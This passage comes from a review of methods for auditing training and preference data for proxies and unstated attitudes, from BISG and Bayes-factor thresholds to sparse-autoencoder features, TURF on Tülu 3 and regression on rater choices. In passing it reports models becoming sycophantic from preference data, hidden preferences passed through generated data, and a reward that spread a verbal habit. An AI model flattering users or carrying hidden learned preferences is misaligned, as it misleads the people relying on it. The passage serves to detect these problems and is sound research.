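Collecting more answers from one model is also no substitute for training several. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the seed used in training, so an auditor would ideally repeat the experiment with newly generated data as well as retrain on the same file.

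An auditor can measure a preference that fits in one word without sampling answers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes calculating the probability that an answer opens with the target animal's name, adding up variants such as "dragon" and "Dragon", and averaging over 50 prompts. This method gives the same result every time and is easy to track during training. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it would not work for an attitude that takes a paragraph to show.

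Whatever the method, a report of a shift should give the rates before and after. In one of van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers naming Trump rose from about 0.06% to 78%, which multiplies the odds by several thousand. Odds ratios can make tiny changes look large. A rise from 0.06% to 0.6% multiplies the odds by about ten, roughly as much as a rise from 50% to 90%.

### Labelling an attribute that nobody recorded

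The auditor needs to test the trained model and also find proxies in the data. Finding them requires knowing which documents came from a source with the attitude, which usually nobody has recorded.

Lenders have the same problem. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain that US credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but generally may not ask applicants for it. Regulators have filled the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address. For a person with surname s and location g, the probability of belonging to group r is

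P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r) × P(s | r) × P(g | r)

where the symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose that 20% of people belong to a group, which makes the odds 1 to 4. If the applicant's surname is three times as common inside the group as outside it, and living in that neighbourhood is four times as common, the odds rise to 12 to 4, or a probability of 75%.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and location are independent within each group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that broad categories violate this assumption. The US census puts people of Indian and Korean descent in one "Asian" group, but someone in that group named Gupta is more likely than others in the group to live in the eastern US. The estimates are still fairly accurate in practice, and they supported a $98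 million fine against a car lender.

BISG works because the census publishes how common each surname is in each group. No census measures how often people with a given attitude use a given phrase, so an auditor of text has to find a substitute.

The easiest label to obtain is the dataset's source, such as a particular forum or contractor. But sources also differ in topic, length and format, and a source label assigns the same attitude to everyone who posted there. The label may also be circular. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a label for how much friction a proposed code change met in review. Its creators dropped the label because anyone could recover it from the review metadata it was meant to summarise. An auditor makes the same mistake by labelling documents by forum and then finding that the forum's formatting predicts the label.

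Rater questionnaires are closer to how researchers identify race, for which *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) calls self-report the gold standard. However, people may report their attitudes less reliably than their race, and researchers cannot give a questionnaire to the people who wrote old web pages. Guessing a rater's state of mind from text is not an adequate substitute for asking. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes text features for this kind of audit but acknowledges that they do not measure raters' preferences directly.

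When a model wrote the data, its known persona can serve as the label. Gisler and colleagues knew which paraphrases came from a dolphin-lover because they had written the persona instruction. Such a label works even when the text looks uninformative. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-lover's number sequences from neutral ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outside experiments, a developer may know which model wrote a dataset but not what that model prefers. The developer can then test the model with a rubric and prompts, much as Gisler and colleagues suggest, though this finds only the attitudes someone thought to test.

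Finally, a language model can read each document and assign a label. This works on any text and scales well, but the model can only detect an attitude that the text shows. If a writer with contempt for some group writes only about microscopes, the label will probably be "no".

### How label errors distort an association

Suppose that 10% of documents come from authors with a certain attitude. A labeller has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it marks 80% of those documents, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the others unmarked. For 1,000 documents, the result is:

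| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Attitude absent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The labeller is right 89% of the time, yet most of the documents it marks as having the attitude don't have it. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of documents with the attitude and 20% of those without it, a gap of 40 percentage points. The phrase then appears in 66 of the 170 marked documents (38.8%) and 174 of the 830 unmarked ones (21.0%). The measured gap is 17.9 points, less than half the true gap.

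A proxy test asks the reverse question, which is how common the attitude is among documents that contain the phrase. If the true rate is p, the labeller will on average mark a share of

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

Suppose the test flags a feature when its true rate reaches 70%. At that rate, the labeller will mark only 59% of the documents with the feature, so Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to 59%. But when the true rate is below one third, this labeller's false alarms outnumber its misses, so a threshold in that range has to go up. In the example, 25% of the documents with the phrase have the attitude, and the labeller marks 27.5% of them. Sharma's proof that the threshold always falls assumes that the labeller marks the right share of documents overall, but this one marks 17% when only 10% have the attitude.

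The correction also assumes that the labeller makes errors at the same rate whether or not the feature is present. Sharma warns against testing ZIP codes with BISG labels, because BISG used the address to make the labels. A language model can cause the same problem if it treats formal writing as a sign of the attitude. If its false-alarm rate is 30% on formal documents and 10% on the rest, and the attitude is equally common in both, it will mark 35% of formal documents and 17% of the others. Formal writing will then appear to be associated with the attitude when it isn't.

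### Errors that correlate with the outcome

Fairness researchers have found that such errors can exaggerate or hide a disparity. Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with the numbers reversed. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. If an auditor labels everyone by the majority group of their neighbourhood, the estimated rates are 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

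The alternative is to keep the probabilities, so that each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. Here that gives exactly the right gap, because neighbours get the same treatment whatever their group. If a bank also favours A over B within each neighbourhood, weighting underestimates the gap, because it spreads the difference between neighbours across both groups.

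Both errors occur in real data. Chen and colleagues studied about 17 million US mortgage applications that included applicants' reported race, which allowed them to check their estimates. When they estimated race from location alone, hard labels overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighted labels understated them. McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on North Carolina voters, who report their race when they register. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points, but the most popular BISG method estimated 24.1. Their own method, which assumes that surnames do not affect party choice among people of the same race in the same place, estimated 48.5.

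Labelling text by its source can distort the apparent link between an attitude and other features of the text. If one forum's posts are both more hostile and longer than another's, a hard source label can exaggerate the link between hostility and length. Giving each post its forum's average hostility can hide a link that exists within the forum. More accurate labels do not necessarily solve this. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, note that labels from AI systems can bias later analysis even when they are more than 90% accurate, because their errors are not random. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds that purely random errors shrink an association, while correlated errors can reverse its sign.

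The usual remedy is to have people label a random subset by hand, measure how far the automatic labels shift the result on that subset, and correct the full result to match. This needs no assumptions about the pattern of the labeller's errors, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ready-made software for it. Keeping the labeller's probabilities instead of only its top answer can make the correction more precise, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026). Rare attitudes require many hand labels to check, though. A random sample of 500 documents from the example would contain only about 50 with the attitude, enough to estimate the labeller's sensitivity to within about 11 percentage points. The auditor can find more of them by oversampling documents the labeller marked as having the attitude, as long as the analysis accounts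 for the oversampling.

Egami and Shin offer a method that needs no hand labels. It estimates the error rates of three or more imperfect labellers from how they agree and disagree. It assumes that the labellers' mistakes are independent once the true label and measured features of the text are taken into account. That assumption is hard to defend for an unstated preference, because if the attitude leaves no readable trace, every labeller will miss the same documents. Human readers will miss them too, so the auditor will need a record of who or what wrote them.

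## Testing features for what they reveal

Once the documents have labels, an auditor can measure proxy capacity, which is how well the features of a document reveal the hidden attribute. A lender would test the columns in its data one at a time and then together. The same procedure works for text, except that someone has to define the features first.

### One feature at a time

The usual measures of association are correlation and mutual information. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute. The version Weerts and colleagues use runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (each determines the other). Both measures are averages over the whole dataset, so a feature can score low even when one of its values reveals the attribute with certainty.

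Weerts and colleagues demonstrate this on the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. All but one of the 19,716 husbands were male, and all but three of the 2,331 wives were female. Yet the mutual information between relationship and sex was only 0.271, because more than half the people had other values, such as "own child", which reveal much less about sex.

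Averages can even rank a less revealing value above a more revealing one. In the same dataset, Sharma found that being born in the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander (0.035) than being born in China did (0.008). But only 1% of the people born in the United States belonged to that group, compared with 97.5% of those born in China. Birth in the United States scores higher because it applies to 43,832 people, while birth in China applies to 122.

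Correlation can also miss a numeric feature that reveals group membership if membership does not steadily rise or fall with the feature. Sharma simulated a feature for which group members were unusually common in a narrow band near the middle of the range. In the most extreme version, group members made up 91% of one tenth of the data and 20% of the whole, but the correlation was only 0.02.

Sharma therefore proposes testing a feature by its most revealing region, where a region is a single value, such as a country, or a range of values. The feature counts as a proxy if the attribute's rate in some region reaches a threshold T. A fixed threshold, such as 95%, would demand far stronger evidence for a rare attribute than for a common one, so Sharma fixes the required Bayes factor B instead and calculates the threshold from the base rate p:

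T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

The formula is Bayes' rule. Before we know the feature, the odds that a record has the attribute are p to 1 − p. Evidence of strength B multiplies the odds by B, making them Bp to 1 − p, and T is the new odds written as a probability. With B = 19 and p = 0.5, even odds become 19 to 1, so T is 95%. With the same B and p = 0.03, odds of 3 to 97 become 57 to 97, so T is about 37%.

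| Base rate | Threshold when B = 19 | Bayes factor needed to reach a fixed 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 614 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 80% | 98.7% | 4.75 |

This matters in practice for small groups. About 3% of the people in the Adult dataset were Asian or Pacific Islanders, which gives a threshold of 38%. Among people born in Japan, 58% were, so the test identified birth in Japan as a proxy, while a 95% cut-off would have missed it.

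Very small regions cause false alarms. A region with one record has a rate of either 0% or 100%, so dividing a feature finely enough will always produce a "proxy". Sharma leaves out values with fewer than 30 records and compares the lower end of a confidence interval, rather than the observed rate, with the threshold. This precaution matters even more for text, where most phrases are rare. In the dolphin experiment, the word "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-lover's paraphrases and once in the control's. Assuming the two sets were the same size, the observed rate is 83% against a base rate of 50%, which looks like a Bayes factor of 5. But the lower bound by Sharma's method is only about 51%, so the word is very weak evidence.

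The formula does not determine B, and the choice can decide the result. In Californian census data, Sharma tested whether having no high-school diploma reveals membership of the category "some other race", which has a base rate of 11.7%. The lower bound was 29%, just above the 28% threshold for B = 3 but far below the 72% threshold for B = 19. Sharma suggests choosing B by looking at features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. A lender that wants to keep its features has a reason to set B high. Sharma works for a lender, Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. The arithmetic is sound regardless, but the choice of B should not be left to the company under audit.

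### Several features together

Testing columns separately cannot find a proxy that combines several of them, such as age and attendance at a school that used to take only boys. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) instead train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other columns together. If no classifier can predict it, a decision based on the same columns can't treat the groups very differently.

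Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of success here. If 3% of people belong to a group, a classifier that labels everyone a non-member is right 97% of the time and has learned nothing. Feldman and colleagues use the balanced error rate, the average of the error rate among members and the error rate among non-members. This classifier gets every member wrong and every non-member right, so its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

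They chose this measure because they could connect it to the four-fifths rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under their version of the rule, a procedure has disparate impact if the minority's selection rate is 80% of the majority's or less. Suppose a bank accepts a share β of minority applicants and has disparate impact by this rule. It must then accept at least β/0.8, or 1.25β, of majority applicants. Now try to guess each applicant's group from the bank's decision alone, by guessing "majority" for everyone accepted and "minority" for everyone rejected. The guess is wrong for a share β of the minority and for at most 1 − 1.25β of the majority, so the balanced error rate is at most

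(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

Any decision with disparate impact can therefore be used to predict the applicant's group at least this well, and so can the columns behind it. If the bank accepts 40% of minority applicants, the limit on the balanced error rate is 45%. If even the best classifier exceeds that limit, the data cannot support a decision with disparate impact at that acceptance rate. In the town with two segregated postcodes, guessing race from postcode is wrong for 10% of each group, far below any such limit, so the data allowed the large disparity that the model produced.

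The guarantee weakens as β falls. At an acceptance rate of 4%, the limit is 49.5%, which is almost impossible to tell from chance. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a high balanced error rate alone never rules out disparate impact. For example, a bank that accepts one majority applicant in a thousand and no minority applicants has the most extreme disparity possible, yet guessing applicants' groups from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.95%.

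In training data, nobody accepts or rejects the writers, so β has no obvious meaning and the balanced error rate loses its link to the four-fifths rule. The rate is still useful as a measure of proxy capacity. An auditor can train a classifier to distinguish documents whose source had the attitude from the rest, test it on documents it has not seen, and report how far its balanced error rate falls below 50%.

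The result depends on the classifier. A low error proves the information is there, but a high error may only mean the classifier was too weak to find it. Feldman and colleagues found that better classifiers were more sensitive detectors of disparate impact. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same type of model for the check as for the deployed system, so that it can find any relationship the system could exploit. By that standard, an audit of language model training data needs a predictor that reads text about as well as a language model does.

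Predicting an attribute from all the features together also shows why removing one proxy often achieves little. An attribute is redundantly encoded when several features each carry the same information about it. Suppose half of the documents come from sources with a certain attitude, and each of many independent features appears in 55% of those documents and 45% of the others. A single feature has a Bayes factor of only 1.22, and guessing the attitude from it is wrong 45% of the time. A majority vote among 101 such features is wrong about 16% of the time, and among 1,001 it is wrong less than once in a thousand. No single feature would come close to a threshold based on B = 19, and deleting any one would barely change the accuracy of the vote.

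An auditor can check for redundant encoding by retraining the classifier without the suspected proxy. If the balanced error rate hardly rises, other features contain the same information.

### Inventing features for text

Individual words are the simplest features to extract, and sometimes they are enough to explain a behavior. Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released its training data, refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search found several training examples in which the assistant refused to give technical details of that phone. Formatting is just as easy to count. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. So among mathematics prompts, LaTeX has a Bayes factor of about 330 in favor of that dataset.

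That dataset is also unusual because 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to the tool and sometimes invents sympy's output. When Murray and colleagues inserted LaTeX into questions from another source, without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

But a model can learn from features other than words and formatting. A list of words has no entry for "polite but evasive", and it treats synonyms as unrelated. Several groups have therefore used language models to propose features. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show a model batches of training examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns that the task does not require. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks the code and sends it back for correction if it doesn't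 match the description. The researchers can then run every rule on the whole dataset with almost no compute.

The method tests each rule against each label with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce such an uneven split. A rule has to pass on one part of the data, after a correction for the number of tests, and again on a separate part. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it would be.

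An association of this size would fail a test that required B = 19, but a model may still use it. Ravuru and Srivastava edited the suspicious patterns out of sentence pairs and checked whether the predictions of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, changed. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Although both models had trained on the same data, only BERT used patterns associated with contradiction. A data audit can find only the patterns available to a model, and two models may use them differently.

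Some features are hard to write as code, such as whether a text "implies a misunderstanding". In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o compare each text with five others chosen at random and propose five features that set it apart. They group near-duplicates, keep one feature from each group, and ask GPT-4o which texts have it. They then keep the features that most help a smaller model predict the original texts. On collections of news articles, product reviews and encyclopaedia entries, these features matched the known categories better than those GPT-4o produced from a single direct request.

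This method summarises a dataset well, but an auditor would have to change two of its settings. By default, it drops any feature that appears in fewer than 5% of texts, although a rare feature can be a very strong proxy. It also scores features by how well they describe a text, but a proxy matters because it reveals the hidden attribute, even if it describes very little of the text.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, get features from a sparse autoencoder instead of asking for them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs. They pass each document through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and record which of 65,536 features become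 active anywhere in the document. A language model describes each feature by comparing passages that activate it with passages that don't. The model that processes the documents doesn't have to be the one that wrote them or the one that will be trained on them.

With so many features, they can look for correlations between any two properties of the text. They score each pair of features i and j by normalised pointwise mutual information:

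NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

Here P(i) is the share of documents with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever appear together. For example, two features that appear only in the same 1% of documents would score log(100)/log(100) = 1. Because each pair of features gets its own score, the method can pick out a rare pairing that an average over the whole dataset would hide. Jiang and colleagues then discard pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet".

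To test the method, the researchers hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder features revealed the correlations. A language model that read the same texts and looked for unexpected patterns found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

Real correlations between features often result from where the text came from. In a sample from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text, features for questions and answers appeared together with features for software because much of the question-and-answer text came from Stack Exchange. An auditor looking for an attitude would have to check whether a feature indicates the attitude or only the website that the text came from.

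Any set of features also has gaps. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features. They suggest that this is because Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder, had removed many of the harmful ones. Someone auditing data for hostility or contempt may need those features.

### Formal words and computer code in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a good test case because every example in its fine-tuning data comes from a known dataset. Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF to connect the model's odd answers with features of this data.

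For each of the roughly 940,000 examples, a language model writes ten short descriptions of the prompt and ten of the response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". TURF converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the 9.4 million prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as one feature. Murray and colleagues first tried clustering whole prompts, but topic and wording were hard to separate.

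When the model gives a bad answer, TURF searches for a cause in four steps:

1. A language model that does not know what was wrong with the answer writes ten descriptions of it. A second model, which does know, picks the ones most responsible. When a single model did both jobs, it tended to repeat the complaint, as in "didn't follow instructions".
2. For each description picked, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
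3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions appears among those training examples.
4. It compares these counts with the features of the prompt that caused the bad answer. The feature with the highest count becomes the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes answered with code that users hadn't requested. TURF traced this to prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", a feature that appeared 831 times among the 1,000 closest matches for responses with extensive code. Murray and colleagues then looked at the word "elucidate" and found that 85% of its about 2,000 uses in the data come from one coding dataset, codealpaca.

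Whether 85% is a lot depends on the size of that dataset. It supplies 107,276 of the 939,344 prompts, or 11.4%. If each use of the word is in a separate prompt, the counts are approximately:

| | Coding dataset | All other datasets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "elucidate" | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Does not | 105,576 | 831,768 | 937,344 |
| Total | 107,276 | 832,068 | 939,344 |

The word appears in 1.58% of the prompts from the coding dataset and 0.036% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of about 44. At a base rate of 11.4%, a prompt containing the word has an 85% chance of coming from the coding dataset. That is well above Sharma's threshold, which is 71% at B = 19, so the word counts as a proxy for the dataset. An audit based on averages would probably have missed it, because more than 98% of the coding prompts don't contain the word and its correlation with the dataset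 is only about 0.11.

"Elucidate" appears in only about 0.2% of all prompts, so it can hardly explain the model's behaviour on its own. It is more likely one of many formal words that point to the same dataset, another case of redundant encoding. Deleting every "elucidate" would leave the others in place. TURF's cluster for formal vocabulary is more useful to an auditor than the single word because it groups these words under one description.

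The hit counts need more care than the word counts. A count of 831 out of 1,000 means that 83% of the closest matches had formal prompts, but interpreting it also requires knowing how common such prompts are elsewhere. The Bayes factor would be about 17 if 5% of other prompts were equally formal, but about 2 if 40% were.

A low hit count can also hide a very strong association. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that other companies' models were made by its own developer, Ai2. TURF traced this to prompts asking who created an AI model. Their hit count was only 212, but the whole dataset contains just 220 prompts about the model's identity. These prompts make up 0.02% of the data and 21% of the matches, so they are about 900 times as common among the matches as in the data. The cluster for formal vocabulary could only match that ratio if it covered less than 0.1% of all prompts. Dividing each hit count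 by the cluster's overall frequency would be a simple improvement to the method.

TURF starts from a known bad answer, so it cannot find a proxy whose effects nobody has noticed. Jiang and colleagues worked in the other direction, from correlations in the data to the model's behaviour. The two approaches found the same pattern in at least one case: Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to certain mathematics problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues found the link between specially formatted problems and this phrase in the training data. Murray and colleagues traced it to problems with two numbered parts, where the phrase appears in 93% of the answers. But the pattern covers more than 100,000 examples, so this agreement is weak evidence of how well either method would find a subtle one.

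The evidence for "elucidate" is a strong association in the data and a model whose behavior matches it. Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data to confirm the causes of some other habits, but not of this one.

### Signals that no named feature carries

An audit of named features can find only what a person or model can describe. In the dolphin experiment, both teachers paraphrased the same sentences, so ten descriptions of each paraphrase would probably be the same for both teachers, except for small differences in style that the descriptions might leave out.

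Number sequences are even harder to test. If a love of owls raises the probability of one number from 1.0% to 1.1%, the Bayes factor is only 1.1. A threshold low enough to flag that number would also flag a great many harmless coincidences.

A classifier that reads whole documents is more likely to succeed because it can combine weak signals without having to identify each one, but it has to be the right kind of classifier. Van der Weijden and colleagues' simple classifier did barely better than chance on number sequences, while the search for the best-fitting system prompt usually identified the teacher's favourite animal from similar data. An auditor who had tried only the simple classifier could easily have concluded that such data was clean.

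Other methods don't use features and instead examine how the data would change the model. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses gradients, the changes to a model's weights that each example would produce. It assumes that the pretrained model predicts a spurious correlation less well than the intended task, so the correlation produces larger gradients. This is plausible for a malicious persona that safety training has suppressed, but less obviously true of a mild fondness for owls, which the pretrained model would already predict well.

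## Auditing preference data and the people who rated it

A preference label records which of two answers a rater chose, but not why. If the chosen answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, a model can learn to be long-winded or to flatter, even if the raters only wanted accurate information. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause the raters' choices. An audit of preference data therefore compares the two answers in each pair, instead of testing documents one at a time.

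### Regression on the differences between answers

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, treats a rater's choice as a noisy comparison of two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 75%.

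A reward model calculates its scores with billions of parameters that nobody can read. The auditor replaces them with a weighted sum of readable features, such as length or politeness. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(β₁Δf₁ + β₂Δf₂ + …)

where Δf₁ is the amount by which answer A exceeds answer B on the first feature. The auditor describes both answers, subtracts one description from the other, and finds the weights β that make the raters' actual choices most probable. This is a logistic regression. A positive weight means that answers with more of the feature win more often when the other listed features are equal.

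Raters comparing two answers can only express preferences about features that differ between them. Movva and colleagues call these features "measurable preferences". They compared two datasets whose raters had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that for the first dataset, PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Those answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. The developers of the second, Community Alignment, prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. An auditor can check how answers differ before paying anyone to rate them.

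### How length can pass for accuracy

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers. In 800 pairs, the more accurate answer is also longer, and in the other 200 it is shorter. The raters ignore accuracy and choose the longer answer 75% of the time.

| | Pairs | Longer answer wins | More accurate answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate answer is longer | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| More accurate answer is shorter | 200 | 150 | 50 |
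| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 650 |

The more accurate answer wins 65% of the time. An auditor who puts only accuracy into the regression gets a weight of ln(650/350), or 0.62, and concludes that the raters reward accuracy.

With both features in the regression, the weights must fit both rows of the table. When the accurate answer is longer, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, so the two weights must add up to ln 3, or 1.10. When it is shorter, its odds are 1 to 3, so the accuracy weight minus the length weight must be −1.10. The only solution is a weight of 0 for accuracy and 1.10 for length.

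Only the 200 pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter can separate the effects of accuracy and length. If there were only 20 such pairs out of 1,000, and raters chose the longer answer in 15 of them, the weights would be the same as before. If raters happened to choose the longer answer in 13 instead, the accuracy weight would rise to 0.24 and the length weight would fall to 0.86, so two choices out of 1,000 would have changed the conclusion. The sum of the weights would still be 1.10. When features are strongly correlated, the estimate of their combined effect can be reliable even though the individual weights are not.

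The individual weights also do not fully predict what training will do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises a result by Shapira and colleagues, who found that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on its covariance with the learned reward across the answers the model gave before this training. If sycophantic answers score higher on average, the model will become more sycophantic, whatever the reason for the higher scores. In the example, rewarding length alone would at first make answers more accurate too, because longer answers tend to be more accurate. That would stop once the model learned to pad its answers. An auditor therefore needs the raw association to predict the early effects of training, and the adjusted weight to predict what happens when the two features are no longer correlated.

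### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, published an early application in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature got a value of +1, 0 or −1. They began their regression by assuming that most weights were close to zero, so a feature needed clear evidence to get a large weight.

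The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. The raters also favored truthful answers.

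Agreement combined two features, one for beliefs the user stated and one for beliefs the user implied. The estimated weights of these two features had the strongest correlation of any two features, at −0.3, so a higher estimate for one tended to come with a lower estimate for the other. Sharma and colleagues reported the combined effect, which is sensible, as the 20 conflicting pairs illustrate.

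The link to the behaviour of trained models was less consistent. Selecting answers or training a model to score highly with the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. A regression on agreement can also miss a problem. It would have found nothing wrong with OLMo 3's preference data, although training on that data made the model much more sycophantic.

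### Letting the data suggest the features

Sharma and colleagues had to choose their 23 features in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that instead uses a language model to turn preference data into readable principles, which people can check for bias. Bravansky and colleagues developed a method that proposes features automatically by comparing texts. They applied it to HH-RLHF and to SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by readers' votes. Preference models built on the resulting features matched or outperformed those built on features written by experts. This shows that automatic features can replace a hand-written list for prediction, but not that the weight on any one feature is correct.

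Movva and colleagues went further by looking for features in the differences between answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had only 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept a feature only if its description let another model identify which answer had more of it. They then estimated each feature's effect on the win rate, holding the difference in word count constant.

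They did this for seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the effects, in percentage points. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users compare chatbots.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
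| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The datasets partly contradict each other. Jokes and informality make a response more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF and PRISM, so a developer who mixes these datasets is training on conflicting signals.

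An auditor could easily misread the weight on sustainability as hostility to environmentalism. Most of the Community Alignment raters (75%) identify as centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The raters were probably punishing answers that strayed from the question. A model could still learn to avoid the subject even where it matters, an unstated preference that the raters themselves did not hold.

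On LMArena, the feature for refusals mostly marked pairs in which one model correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores did not drop significantly. In this case, the pairs the regression found did shape the reward model.

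Still, the regression adjusts each feature for length but not for the other features, so the effect estimated for one feature can reflect another feature correlated with it. Movva and colleagues checked one suspicious case, LMArena users' dislike of answers that avoided sexual content, and found that the effect remained after controlling for refusals.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) returns to a fixed list of traits but makes it easy to compare datasets. A language model judges which answer in a pair shows a trait more. The method measures how much those judgements agree with the raters' choices beyond chance, then multiplies this by the share of pairs in which the answers clearly differ on the trait. The resulting "strength" runs from −1 to 1. On Chatbot Arena data, it was 0.16 for verbosity and 0.11 for factual correctness. If the answers differed in every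 pair, 0.16 would mean that the more verbose answer won 58% of the time.

These scores do not adjust for length, so, like the totals in the 1,000-pair example, they cannot separate verbosity from correctness. Findeis and colleagues say that by "encouraged" they mean only that a trait correlates with the raters' choices.

### Auditing a reward signal in production

The same comparison works when the scores come from an automatic reward instead of a rater. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The company compared answers to the same task with and without those words, so differences between tasks could not explain a difference in scores. One reward, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

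The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, and suspected that reusing the model's own answers as training data reinforced it. The company knew to search for the word only because a safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to check for them.

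### What a list of features leaves out

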